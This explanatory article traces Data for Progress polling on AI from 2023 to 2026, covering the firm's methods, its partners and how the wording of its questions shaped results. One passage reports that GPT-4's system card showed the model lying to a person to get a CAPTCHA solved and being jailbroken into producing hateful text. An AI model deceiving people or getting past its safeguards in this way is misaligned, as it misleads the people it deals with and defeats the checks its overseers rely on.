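# Data for Progress polling on artificial intelligence: origins, partners and changes in framing, 2023–2026

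## What Data for Progress is and how its polls are made

Data for Progress is an American think tank, polling firm and advocacy group that works for progressive causes, mostly with Democratic politicians. The activist Sean McElwee, the computational scientist Colin McAuliffe and the political scientist Jon Green founded it in 2018. Since March 2023 it has surveyed US voters about artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes alone and sometimes with campaign groups such as Accountable Tech, Friends of the Earth and Demand Progress (a separate organization). The early questions were about slowing AI development. Later questions covered the duties of AI companies, and then military use, surveillance and data centers.

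In *Our Mission*, Data for Progress offers polling, policy writing and messaging advice to "progressive causes, campaigns, and candidates". It also advertises its press reach, which it uses to show people that progressive ideas are popular, so its polls openly serve a purpose beyond measuring opinion.

### The Green New Deal and access to Democratic leaders

The firm became known for its work on the Green New Deal, a plan to cut carbon emissions through public investment and guaranteed jobs. Its 2018 report on the idea called for fully clean electricity by 2035 (Carbon Brief, 2018), a jobs guarantee and replanting 40 million acres of public land. To show that voters would accept such a program, Data for Progress commissioned YouGov Blue, another pollster, to survey 1,515 eligible voters. In that poll, 55 percent of registered voters supported a green jobs guarantee, according to Gizmodo's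 *Most Americans Think We Can Save the Planet and Create Jobs*.

In *Sean McElwee's media influence* (2019), a Columbia Journalism Review profile, McElwee argued that polling on new proposals was scarce because Gallup and Pew had asked the same questions for years. Repeating questions helps track opinion over time but gives politicians little information about new proposals. Data for Progress asked about those proposals, such as compensation for the descendants of slaves. McElwee gave dozens of reporters access to the data, including unwelcome results. A consultant to the firm told the magazine that its numbers on abolishing the federal immigration enforcement agency, one of McElwee's own causes, were "abysmal". Many respondents first encounter a new proposal in the poll question itself, so the wording influences their answers more than it would on a familiar subject.

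In June 2021, Lisa Lerer reported in The New York Times that President Biden mentioned Data for Progress in private calls, and that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, joined its leaders for news conferences and worked with them on legislation. David Freedlander reported in New York magazine (2022) that activist groups, including the climate group Sunrise Movement, relied on the firm for language to present their ideas to a wider public.

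### McElwee's departure

McElwee also bet on elections. He put $20,000 on Biden to win in 2020 and encouraged his staff to bet on races they were polling, on the theory that a wager forces a pollster to work out what he believes. Clients worried that he was trading on inside knowledge. By late 2022, some employees were also uneasy about his advising Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend without limit) paid Data for Progress for polling.

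A week after the November 2022 midterm elections, an anonymous Twitter user alleged in a student newspaper that the firm had fudged its numbers to fit its bets. The newspaper withdrew the article, and the user told New York magazine that he had made things up, including a $50,000 loss he had attributed to McElwee. The polling site FiveThirtyEight later barred polls from McElwee but kept those from Data for Progress. The Daily Beast, reporting that decision, wrote that McElwee "was not found to have manipulated any poll data".

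Some accounts date McElwee's exit to November and others to December because it came in stages. On November 18 the senior staff told him they would all leave if he didn't, and he began to negotiate terms. After criminal charges against Bankman-Fried became public on December 12, the board heard an allegation that McElwee had pressed an employee to join a straw-donor scheme, in which people make political donations with someone else's money. The board and Tides Advocacy, the firm's fiscal sponsor, then fired him. McElwee's lawyer called the accusation "categorically false", and the employee also denied it.

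Danielle Deiseroth replaced McElwee as interim executive director before the first AI survey appeared. In the fall of 2025, Data for Progress announced the appointment of its current executive director, Ryan O'Donnell, who had worked on its election polling since 2019.

### From panel to published table

The firm has used text messages, telephone calls and mail as well as the internet for election polls. Its AI surveys use a web panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer online surveys. These are nonprobability samples because the pollster does not draw names at random from a list of all voters, so people have no known chance of selection. Their accuracy depends on what the pollster does afterwards.

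Johannes Fischer, then the firm's lead survey methodologist, described the procedure in 2022 in *How We’re Thinking About Polling the Midterms*. Data for Progress recruits respondents through several online marketplaces and sets quotas to keep any one group from dominating the sample. It uses screening questions and automatic checks to identify respondents who answer too fast, pay no attention or lie about themselves, then removes them or gives their answers less weight. Fischer called this a delicate balance because screening strict enough to catch every professional survey-taker would also exclude genuine respondents, particularly poorer ones.

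Next the firm estimates the makeup of the electorate that the sample should match, using census data, a commercial voter file (a database of registered voters and the elections they took part in) and a model of who is likely to turn out. Data for Progress usually reports on these "likely voters" rather than all adults, so people who seldom vote, many of them young, count for little in its results. According to *The Tech Behind Data for Progress*, by Katz-Brown, Thomas and colleagues, the default weight for national samples as of June 2023 matched the electorate of the 2022 midterms, though the firm's software also computed weights for all adults.

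The matching is done by raking. Suppose college graduates make up half of the respondents but only 40 percent of the target electorate. Raking multiplies each graduate's weight by 0.8 and everyone else's by 1.2. It then does the same for age, which slightly upsets the balance on education, so it repeats the adjustments until every variable matches the target. Data for Progress also limits how large or small a weight can get, so that a handful of unusual respondents cannot swing a result.

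Fischer listed the weighting variables as age, gender, education, race, how urban the respondent's area is, "vote recall" and survey engagement. The short method notes published with surveys are less detailed, and their wording has changed. The notes for the 2023 and 2024 AI surveys mention "voting history", while those for the 2026 surveys mention "recalled presidential vote", a phrase that Data for Progress (2025) was already using in August 2025. Read literally, the first means whether someone voted in past elections, and the second means which presidential candidate they remember choosing. But vote recall was already on Fischer's list in 2022, so the firm may have changed only its description.

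Weighting on a remembered vote can also bias a poll, because some people misreport how they voted. Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting, in *Total Recall Bias*, a study from the election research group State Navigate, found that a disproportionate number of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 no longer say they did. Many now report a third-party vote or none. If a pollster weights those who still report voting for Trump up to his real share of the vote, his loyal supporters count for too much. Nuttycombe and colleagues put the likely effect at about two points against Democrats in a congressional vote poll, or one point on a more cautious estimate.

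Data for Progress usually publishes a survey as a set of charts with two kinds of table. Toplines give the overall percentages for each question, and cross-tabulations break them down by party, age and other traits. In the tables for its August 2025 survey, it left out any subgroup with fewer than 50 people. Charts carry a tiny six-character code that lets staff trace a published number back to the survey and weights used to produce it. Katz-Brown and colleagues say that the firm deletes no responses and that a chart or table can go through many drafts with staff and partners before publication.

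### What the margin of error covers

Each survey comes with a margin of error, the range within which chance in sampling would usually leave a result. For a percentage *p* from a sample of *n* people, the standard formula at 95 percent confidence is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The margin is widest when *p* is one half, which makes *p*(1 − *p*) equal to 0.25, and pollsters normally quote that worst case. For 1,226 respondents, about the usual size of a national Data for Progress sample:

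1.96 × √(0.25/1,226) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

The firm rounds this to 3. For a subgroup of 277 people in the same survey, the formula gives about 5.9 points, so a five-point difference between two such groups may well be due to chance.

Data for Progress often reports net support, the percentage in favor minus the percentage against, as in "+35-point margin". The margin of error on net support can be twice that on a single percentage, because a respondent who switches sides lowers one percentage and raises the other. It can be up to 5.6 points for the full sample and nearly 12 for the group of 277.

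This arithmetic assumes a random sample of the population, which a web panel is not. Some news organizations don't report such polls for that reason. ABC News, for example, requires a probability-based sample in nearly all cases. Weighting also adds some uncertainty, because a sample in which some people count double provides less information than an unweighted sample of the same size.

Past elections give a rough idea of how much error the formula leaves out. With samples of 1,226, chance alone would produce an average error of about 2.3 points on the gap between two candidates. The actual average is 5.9 points for polls taken in the last three weeks before elections since 1998, according to Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?*. Many of those polls had smaller samples, and some covered primaries, which are harder to poll, but these factors explain only part of the difference.

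The formula also leaves out the effect of the question's wording, which can be large. Data for Progress once split a sample in two and asked each half about the same minimum-wage increase in different words. Net support was +37 when the question described a wage of $9.50 an hour that would rise by $1.50 each year, and +23 when it described $15 an hour by 2025. The firm's *Stop Answering Our Texts* (2021) presented this as advice to Democrats on how to sell the policy, but it is also a warning to readers of polls, because either number could have been reported alone under an accurate headline.

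### The election record

Election results let pollsters check their accuracy. Data for Progress overestimated Democrats in 2020, as did most of the industry. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, AAPOR (2022), found that national polls in the final two weeks of the campaign were 3.9 points too favorable to Biden. In *Memo*, the firm's own review, McAuliffe, Fischer and colleagues concluded that conservative white voters were opting out of polls while liberals, especially liberal activists, were opting in. The newsletter announcing these findings began by asking readers to stop answering the firm's surveys.

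In 2022 the firm's polls erred in the other direction, overestimating Republicans by an average of 1.9 points on the margin, according to its *DFP 2022 Polling Accuracy Report* (2022). The largest errors in each direction were nine points, toward Democrats in the Florida Senate race and toward Republicans in Vermont's. By the firm's calculation, it was still more accurate than the average public pollster. Joseph Campbell, who wrote a history of polling failures, was more critical. He noted that its polls had pointed to the wrong Senate winners in Arizona and Nevada, and that it had put online an unfinished press release claiming it was the most accurate pollster of the midterms, with "xx" in place of the numbers. Both assessments can be right, because even a small error can put the wrong candidate ahead in a close race.

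This record may apply only partly to surveys on AI. Data for Progress said in the 2022 report that policy polling "is not subject to the same biases", and simple arithmetic partly supports that claim. Suppose 80 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans favor a rule, and the sample has two points too few Democrats and two points too many Republicans. That error changes the gap between the parties' candidates by about four points but support for the rule by only 0.4 points.

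In the most recent failure, in November 2026, polls across the industry understated Democrats by 3.5 points on average. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) traced most of the error to the models used to identify likely voters, and found that those that relied most on past voting did worst. Data for Progress trained its turnout models on past voting, at least in 2022. But estimating the electorate to be a few points too Republican would also barely change the result on a question where the parties mostly agree.

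The harder problem is that some people differ from their neighbors in ways no weighting variable captures. The firm found that respondents who answered more than one of its surveys were more likely to approve of Biden than others with the same demographic profile. Similarly, people who sign up to answer questions online may use AI more than other voters do, or feel differently about it, and nothing on Fischer's list would correct for that. Election results can't show whether this happened. The 2022 record is also a poor guide here because it combined methods whose errors partly canceled out. Text-message samples leaned Republican that year, while web panels, which the AI surveys use, leaned Democratic.

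### Who asks and who pays

Data for Progress publishes some surveys under its name alone and co-releases others under both its name and a partner's, such as a 2021 poll on a voting-rights bill with the news site Vox and a 2025 poll with the environmental group Air Alliance Houston. A commissioned survey is one that an outside group paid for. A survey can be both co-released and commissioned, but a shared byline is not evidence that the partner paid, since the partner may have contributed only questions, expertise or publicity.

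The firm discloses little about who pays for its polls. The method note on the August 2025 tables gives the dates, sample size, language, weighting and margin of error, but not the funding. ABC News, by comparison, will not use a poll unless it knows who sponsored it. Data for Progress does disclose its general sources of income. It has paying clients, though under McElwee it prided itself on refusing corporate ones. It also sells newsletter subscriptions and, in an appeal titled *Go monthly for DFP*, asks for monthly donations to keep its research free to the public. The firm began as a project of Tides Advocacy and now operates as Data for Progress, Inc. Both are 501(c)(4) organizations, nonprofits that US law allows to lobby and does not require to name their donors publicly.

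For an advocacy group, a poll is a cheap way to get news coverage and legislators' attention. A campaigner who wants a new rule for AI companies can tell a senator that most voters in both parties already support it, and reporters can put the number in a headline. Polls also help the group choose its words. Chris Skovron of Civiqs, a polling company that worked with Data for Progress, told CJR that Democrats shied away from left-wing positions "because they don’t understand how popular they are". On this view, a favorable poll removes Democrats' mistaken fear that these positions are unpopular.

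The people who stand to gain from a result may also help write the questions, and a partner has little reason to publicize a survey that went badly. McElwee was willing to share poor numbers, but no rule requires partners to do the same. Full toplines offer some protection because they let readers compare the exact question with the headline.

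## The first AI survey in 2023: slowing development and creating a federal regulator

Data for Progress had already been conducting polls on technology for several years when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of those polls were about monopoly and covered companies that nearly every respondent knew, such as Amazon, Google and Facebook.

### Big Tech before ChatGPT

In 2019 the firm and YouGov Blue asked 1,200 registered voters about breaking up large technology companies so that they could not favor content they profit from. Support was 68 percent among Democrats and 67 percent among Republicans, according to Statista's *Majority of Americans in Favor of Breaking up Big Tech*. A January 2021 poll with Vox found 59 percent support for a breakup, according to Competition Policy International's *Americans want to break up Big Tech*. The question in that poll, which appears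 in eMarketer's *US Adults Who Support Proposals for the Federal Government to Break Up* (2021), encouraged a yes answer because it described companies selling off competitors "that they purchased to stifle competition" and gave no argument against a breakup.

The firm also asked about misinformation, foreign breaches of American data and the safety of minors. *Voters Want to Take on Big Tech Companies*, Burton and Winter's memo on a May 2021 survey, reported particularly high concern about children. But competition remained the main theme. That October, 45 percent of voters were "very concerned" about Big Tech crushing its competitors and 41 percent were "a little concerned". Data for Progress' *Voters Still Want to Rein in Big Tech* (2021) combined these into 86 percent who were "distressed", which overstated the concern of those who had chosen "a little". The post also attacked the companies'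 lobbying, citing almost $20 million that Facebook spent in 2020.

Much of this polling supported particular bills, especially the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products. Evans (2021) reported a Data for Progress poll in which 87 percent of Iowa Republicans at least somewhat supported the bill. A month later, the firm's national figure for Republicans was 46 percent, according to a list of polls that WRAL TechWire published. Sampling error can't explain a gap that wide. Part of it may be due to Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, being one of the bill's sponsors.

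In May 2022 the firm surveyed 1,031 likely voters aged 18 to 25, and 61 percent backed the same bill after reading a short description. The Hill's *Gen Z voters support measures to rein in tech giants* reports that the Tech Oversight Project released the results. The project is an antitrust campaign funded mostly by the Omidyar Network and the Economic Security Project. Berke's *A Bipartisan Majority of Voters Are Concerned About the Impact Big Tech* reports that in another survey before ChatGPT, 64 percent of voters wanted stronger regulation of big technology companies because the companies "pick winners and losers in the market". Respondents also supported the ACCESS Act, a bill to let people move their data between platforms, by 70 to 13 percent.

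### The March 2023 survey

Data for Progress published its first AI survey on May 10, 2023, without a partner. Suhan Kacholia, a student and polling intern, wrote up the results in *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI*. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports a sample of 1,194 likely voters in its running list, *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022). It dates the poll to March 24, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4.

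Fifty-five percent of the voters had heard "nothing at all" about ChatGPT, and 10 percent had heard "a lot". Awareness varied widely by age and education. Fifty-nine percent of voters aged 18 to 34 had heard at least a little, while 62 percent of voters over 65 and 63 percent of voters without a college degree had heard nothing.

Respondents then read about what ChatGPT could do and how it might affect various industries. Asked how they felt about its impact on their own lives, 47 percent were "concerned", 19 percent "indifferent" and 16 percent "scared". In the youngest group, 32 percent were concerned, compared with 55 percent in the oldest. The youngest were also more likely to call themselves "excited" or "optimistic" (21 percent each).

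Four policy questions followed. They differed in what respondents read before answering:

| Policy | What respondents read | For | Against | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down AI progress | Messages for and against | 56% | 35% | 52% for | 58% for |
| Create a federal agency to regulate AI | A neutral description | 62% | 27% | +63 net | +18 net |
| Make companies disclose training data | A description in favor | 79% | 11% | 83% for | 76% for |
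| Take antitrust action against major tech companies | Messages for and against | 66% | 23% | 64% for | 67% for |

In the question on slowing down, agreeing meant preferring slower progress even if the United States gave up some short-term growth and international competitiveness. Independents, at 57 percent, were close to Republicans. The six-point gap between Republicans and Democrats could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

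The agency was the only proposal that clearly divided the parties, though more Republicans supported it than opposed it. The idea came from Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, who had argued in The New York Times in January for a body of AI experts that could set standards and react quickly to new developments.

### From dangerous models to powerful companies

Kacholia's first argument for regulation was that researchers often could not explain how a model reached its answers, and that experts wanted time to understand the technology. The post cited GPT-4's system card, in which OpenAI described the model's risks and the tests it had run. According to Kacholia, the card showed that GPT-4 could lie to a person to get help with a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) and could order research chemicals online. Users could also make it produce hateful text with a "jailbreak",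 a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards.

The post then turned to ownership, noting that a few companies, including Google and Microsoft, controlled many of the leading AI products. It argued that if other businesses built their apps on models like GPT, and OpenAI's new "plugins" connected those models to outside services, companies that were already powerful would gain still more influence. The firm had been making the same argument about online platforms since 2019.

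The remedies only loosely match the dangers. Disclosing training data might help outsiders trace biased or hateful output to its source, but it would reveal much less about whether a model will deceive someone. Antitrust action could even work against a slowdown, because more companies of similar strength might race harder to release products first. Kacholia did not discuss that conflict. But the combination had an obvious advantage with a progressive audience, because people who had never thought about the safety of AI models already had opinions about Google and Microsoft. Support for antitrust action was 66 percent, close to the 64 percent in Berke's survey who wanted stronger regulation of the same industry. Many respondents were probably expressing a view of Big Tech that they had held before they heard of ChatGPT.

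### Opinions about an unfamiliar product

If most respondents had never heard of ChatGPT, they learned about it from the pollster, perhaps a minute before being asked about regulating it. A question that follows facts or arguments (an informed question) measures how people react to that information, and is a poor guide to what they thought beforehand.

Other surveys also found low awareness. *Artificial Intelligence Survey Results* (Clermont, 2023) reported that half of the 1,326 voters surveyed by the polling company Change Research in March 2023 had never heard of ChatGPT. Pew Research Center (2023) found that 42 percent of the 10,701 adults it surveyed that month had never heard of it. Pew's question explained that ChatGPT was an AI program for creating text, which may have helped some respondents remember it. By early 2025, the share who had heard nothing about ChatGPT had fallen to 20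 percent (Pew Research Center, 2025).

People can still have a reasonable view about who should regulate a product they don't know. In Clermont's survey, 66 percent wanted Congress to regulate AI for safety, and 18 percent preferred to leave it to entrepreneurs and technical experts. Data for Progress repeated its agency question with 1,191 likely voters in September 2023 and again got 62 to 27 percent. So the March result was more than a brief reaction to news about GPT-4, although identical totals don't prove that individuals would have given the same answer twice.

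Other pollsters got similar results with different wording on two of the four policies. Data for Progress found 79 percent support for disclosing training data, but its respondents had read only the case in favor, which could have inflated the figure. In April, Ipsos asked about making companies disclose information such as data sources and training processes, and AI Impacts lists 77 percent in support. On a federal regulator, supporters outnumbered opponents in every poll on the list, though support ranged from 50 percent in a Public First poll to 70 percent in one by Rethink Priorities, a research organization.

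Poll results depended partly on how easily respondents could decline to answer. The Tech Oversight Project, which had released the 2022 poll of young voters, hired Change Research to survey 1,208 registered voters between April 28 and May 2, 2023. Change Research's *Nationwide Survey* (2023) gives the full wording. One question asked whether Congress or technology companies should be the "driving force" behind AI policy. Congress got 41 percent and the companies 20 percent, while 39 percent chose "not sure". In another, 54 percent wanted Congress to act swiftly and 15 percent thought that regulation would stifle innovation. The remaining 31 percent were unsure, even though the option for swift action promised "maximum benefit to society with minimal risks". In the Data for Progress survey, only about one in ten took no side on slowing AI development or on creating a federal agency.

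Tech Oversight Project's *By 2-to-1 margin, voters nationwide want Congress to regulate AI* (2023) left undecided voters out of its headline. In the release, the group's deputy director, Kyle Morse, warned that tech giants would use AI to "further cement their monopoly power". Kacholia gave a similar warning a few days later. Morse also said that most Americans did not trust Big Tech to put safety first, though neither question had asked about this.

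Support for slowing AI development varied far more. In August 2023 a new advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute, released a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters in which 72 percent wanted to slow it down. The institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reports that 8 percent wanted to speed it up, although AI Impacts lists 12 percent for that question and 8 percent for another. The institute wanted to prevent catastrophes, including human extinction, and said little about monopoly. Its question did not mention lost growth or competitiveness, which probably helps explain why its majority was larger than the 56 percent in March.

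The same 1,001 people gave quite different answers as the wording changed. After brief arguments, 82 percent said "we should go slowly and deliberately". Fewer (62 percent) agreed it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly, and 49 percent supported a legally enforced pause on advanced research. In the same poll, 56 percent favored a federal regulator, 14 percent opposed one and 30 percent were unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

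Public First's result casts the most doubt on the Data for Progress finding. In March 2023, the month of the ChatGPT survey, Public First let people choose to keep AI development at about its current pace. That was the most popular answer, at 39 percent, while 33 percent wanted to slow down and 11 percent to accelerate. The Data for Progress survey offered no such option between its two messages, so some of the 56 percent who chose the cautious message may have been content with the current pace and found that message more sensible than the other.

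Few people cared strongly about AI, either. Fewer than 1 percent of Americans named it as the country's most important issue, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). The March survey is therefore good evidence that voters were open to regulating AI, but much weaker evidence that a majority wanted to slow its development at a cost to the economy. AI Impacts also cautions that Data for Progress might publish a survey or hold it back depending on the results.

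### The pace of AI in 2026

Opinion is firmer now than in 2023. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, in which 64 percent of adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. About a quarter chose "about right", an option the 2023 question lacked, but a majority still said too fast. The 2,140 respondents came from a probability-based panel. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the figure at 63 percent, with 16 percent unsure.

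The 56 percent from March 2023 came from a choice between two policies, so it is the wrong baseline for measuring the change. A 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, is a closer match because it asked whether development was too fast, too slow or fine. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49 percent said too fast, 30 percent said fine and 19 percent were uncertain. From that 49 percent, the share who think AI is moving too fast has grown by roughly 15 points in three years.

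The partisan difference has also reversed. In March 2023, Republicans were slightly more supportive than Democrats of slowing AI development, but in the AP-NORC poll 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, but a 22-point gap is too large to be chance. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that President Trump has opposed a slowdown on the ground that China would gain an advantage. Sixty-seven percent of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. Voters had few political cues on AI in 2023, and many may now be taking them from their view of the president rather than from trust in either party. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

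## What AI companies owe the public: surveys with Accountable Tech and Friends of the Earth, 2023–2024

From December 2023, Data for Progress asked less about the pace of AI and more about what AI companies should have to disclose, label and test. It worked on many of these questions with two campaign groups, Accountable Tech and Friends of the Earth, and the questions closely followed the groups' demands.

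### The two partners

Accountable Tech started in May 2020 as a small group opposing the power of large technology companies. It first became known for attacking "surveillance advertising", its term for advertising that depends on collecting user data. Its *About Our Mission* treats generative AI as a new threat from the same companies. In August 2023, the group and two others proposed requiring companies to prove that their AI systems are not harmful, according to its *About Our Impact*. After five years, its executive director, Nicole Gill, announced that it was closing in favor of a youth-led partner, Design It For Us (Gill, *A message from Accountable Tech*).

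Friends of the Earth is a much older environmental organization. It campaigns on AI through Climate Action Against Disinformation, a coalition it helped to found, and objects that data centers use a great deal of energy and that AI makes false claims about the climate easy to produce. In March 2024, Friends of the Earth's *Artificial Intelligence A Threat to Climate Change, Energy Usage and Disinformation* announced a coalition report that called for public reporting of energy use, proof that products are safe and penalties for companies that cause harm.

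Both groups had already signed two letters whose first demand was that companies publicly report the energy use and emissions of their AI models. One went to Senator Schumer on September 12, 2023, according to EPIC (2023), a privacy group that also signed it. The other went to President Biden around the start of that year's United Nations climate conference.

### Energy use and climate disinformation

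On December 3, 2023, Data for Progress and both partners put that demand to 1,226 likely voters, almost word for word. *Voters Strongly Believe in Public Reporting Requirements and Bias Prevention* (Springs 2023) reported that 69 percent said companies should have to publish the energy use and emissions of AI models. Support rose to 76 percent after respondents read that AI data centers consumed more energy than the commercial airline industry.

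In the last question, 80 percent of respondents, including 76 percent of Republicans, wanted companies to show what they do to stop their models from producing climate disinformation. That support is high for a question that mentions climate, although few people of any party would defend disinformation.

The airline comparison changed before it reached the survey. It came from Bloomberg Línea's *How Companies Are Seeking to Reduce the ‘Invisible Emissions’ of Digitization*, which reported that data centers produced 2.5 percent of human carbon dioxide emissions and aviation 2.1 percent. In the copy of its letter to Schumer posted by EPIC, the coalition correctly presented this as a claim about carbon. In its letter to Biden, published by Friends of the Earth (2023), it cited the same article to claim that data centers used more *energy* than airlines. Survey respondents read a third version,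 about *AI* data centers, although the article covered all data centers.

Even the original comparison was probably wrong. The International Energy Agency's *AI and climate change* attributes about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the electricity that data centers use, which is 0.5 percent of the 35,000 million tonnes from burning fuel worldwide. If aviation's share is 2.1 percent, it emits about four times as much. AI accounts for only part of the data-center total, but that part is growing fast. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* cites an increase in AI servers' energy use from 2 terawatt-hours in 2017 to 40 in 2023. This growth is a reasonable argument for disclosure, and the survey could have used it instead.

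The legal reporting requirement in the poll also went further than the bill that Friends of the Earth's political arm endorsed. That bill, by Senator Edward Markey, would create standards for measuring AI's environmental effects and a voluntary system for reporting them.

### Deepfakes and the 2024 election

In January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. Data for Progress then ran two surveys within a week, one partly about these images and the other about deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of a person) in the coming election. Fairclough and Blank combined the results in one post, *Voters Overwhelmingly Believe in Regulating Deepfakes and the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, crediting the election questions to Data for Progress and Accountable Tech and the rest to Data for Progress alone. *Artificial Intelligence Public Polling*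 (2024), a slide deck from the communications firm Seven Letter, gives the sample for most of the questions. It omits the two on proposed legislation, but Fairclough and Blank attribute those to the survey Data for Progress ran alone.

| Question | Partner | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about deepfakes of politicians in the election | Accountable Tech | 1,225 (February 2–5) | 80% concerned |
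| Require labels on AI content used to influence an election | Accountable Tech | 1,225 (February 2–5) | 83% for, 10% against |
| State bills requiring creators to disclose fake content | None | 1,231 (January 31–February 1) | At least 80% for in each party group |
| DEFIANCE Act | None | 1,231 (January 31–February 1) | At least 85% for in each party group |
| Biden order: assess AI risks in critical government sectors | None | 1,231 (January 31–February 1) | 73% for, 15% against |
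| Biden order: create a national AI research database | None | 1,231 (January 31–February 1) | 68% for, 16% against |
| Biden order: hire more AI specialists in government | None | 1,231 (January 31–February 1) | 57% for, 28% against |

The DEFIANCE Act, a bipartisan Senate proposal to let people sue anyone who made a sexually explicit deepfake of them without their consent, had the highest support in either survey. There is little reason to doubt this result, because the victim and the harm are easy to understand and respondents didn't need an opinion on AI in general. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* describes a later survey that also found support above 80 percent in both parties for protecting people's voices and likenesses. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate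 images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

Eighty percent of voters were concerned about election deepfakes, 47 percent "very" and 33 percent "somewhat". Data for Progress left out the 15 percent who were "only a little" concerned, a stricter count than in its 2021 post on Big Tech. Only 11 percent of voters thought they could tell whether AI had generated an image, video or audio clip, while 30 percent thought they could not and 50 percent said it depended. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* concluded that the worst predictions for 2024 did not come true, but that there was too little data to say how much deepfakes had mattered.

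The three parts of Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI were less popular than the deepfake bills. Respondents read that the Biden administration had taken these actions, so some were probably judging the president. For most other questions, Fairclough and Blank pointed to agreement among Democrats, independents and Republicans. For these actions they mentioned only majorities of voters and of independents, which suggests that at least one lacked a Republican majority. In 2025 Trump rolled back AI protections that Biden had introduced, as Gill noted in Accountable Tech's *Trump reboots AI policy* (2025).

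### Schumer's AI roadmap

Accountable Tech and Data for Progress ran two more surveys together in June 2024. The first, of 1,211 likely voters on June 20–24, asked about AI features in products such as Google Search and Instagram. Voters split almost evenly, with 46 percent approving and 45 percent disapproving, and 65 percent had rarely or never used such features in the past month, according to tables from Data for Progress (2024). Accountable Tech's *Consumer Sentiment on AI Technologies* (2024) described "an overwhelming lack of consumer interest in AI". Overall, 52 percent of voters were not interested and 37 percent were, while among voters under 45, 51 percent were interested and 41 percent were not.

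The other survey supported a campaign already under way. On May 15 Schumer, another Democratic senator and two Republican senators had published a "roadmap" for AI policy. It recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, Fortune (2024) reported. Within hours Accountable Tech held a roundtable in the Senate to oppose the plan, which it thought served the industry. Michael Khoo of Friends of the Earth accused Schumer of "slow-walking real regulations".

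On June 26–27, Data for Progress told 1,225 likely voters that "some lawmakers in Congress" were proposing to spend "nearly $32 billion of taxpayer money" on AI research and development in the United States. Sixty percent opposed the proposal and 34 percent supported it (Data for Progress, 2024). Fifty-four percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans opposed it. The method note for this survey has "2020 recalled vote" in place of "voting history", so the firm had changed this wording by mid-2024.

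Respondents read nothing about safeguards or about the competition with China that had helped persuade the senators to act, and they were not told how many years the $32 billion would cover. Accountable Tech's *Public Support for AI Consumer Protections*, which presented the results on July 18, 2024, described it as annual spending, while Fortune reported it as a three-year total. The figure comes from a national commission that in 2021 recommended raising non-defense AI research spending to $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026. Spending in fiscal 2025 was about $3.3 billion, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Innovation Lightbulb*.

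Respondents then read that "other advocates" wanted taxpayer money invested in "AI companies, like Amazon and Google" only after Congress had required safety guidelines and third-party testing of products before their sale to the public. Asked to choose between two statements, 73 percent preferred that Congress not fund AI research until it had passed such laws, and 18 percent preferred that it fund the research whether or not it passed them.

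Finally, respondents read that Big Tech firms had spent $64 million lobbying members of Congress, "including Senator Chuck Schumer", before the proposal came out. The survey did not specify the period or the issues. Opposition to the proposed spending rose to 68 percent. In a separate question, 60 percent said that knowing companies in an industry had lobbied officials lowered their trust in those officials' legislation about that industry.

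Schumer had worked with Data for Progress a few years earlier, but he was the only roadmap sponsor its survey named alongside a large sum of lobbying money. The firm was evidently willing to help a progressive campaign against the most senior Democrat in the Senate.

### What a second answer measures

The airline comparison and the lobbying figure both turned an ordinary question into an informed one, with the same people answering before and after.

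| Group | For required energy reporting, before and after the airline comparison | Against AI spending, before and after the lobbying figure |
|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | 69% → 76% | 60% → 68% |
| Democrats | 79% → 84% | 54% → 59% |
| Independents | 67% → 76% | 63% → 73% |
| Republicans | 60% → 69% | 66% → 73% |

The first number in each pair is the better estimate of what voters thought beforehand, and the second includes their reaction to what they had just read.

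Chance is an unlikely explanation for either change. Let *b* be the share of people who switch toward a position and *c* the share who switch away from it. The change is *b* − *c*, and its margin of error in a random sample of *n* people is:

1.96 × √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*)

Asking the same people twice can detect smaller changes in opinion than polling two separate samples, because separate samples contain different people. If 7 percent of the 1,226 respondents in December moved toward required reporting and nobody moved away, the margin of error on the seven-point change would be about 1.4 points. If 12 percent moved toward it and 5 percent moved away, the change would still be seven points, but the margin would be 2.3. With two separate samples of that size, the margin would be about 3.5 points.

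Repeating a question after showing respondents a damning fact is a poor way to find out whether the fact changed their minds. They can guess which way the pollster expects them to move, and some will move that way. A better test would show the fact to a random half of the sample and compare the halves, as Data for Progress did with its two descriptions of a minimum-wage increase. In the roadmap survey, respondents also read the argument about Amazon, Google and safety testing between their two answers on the spending, so the eight-point rise cannot be attributed to the lobbying figure alone.

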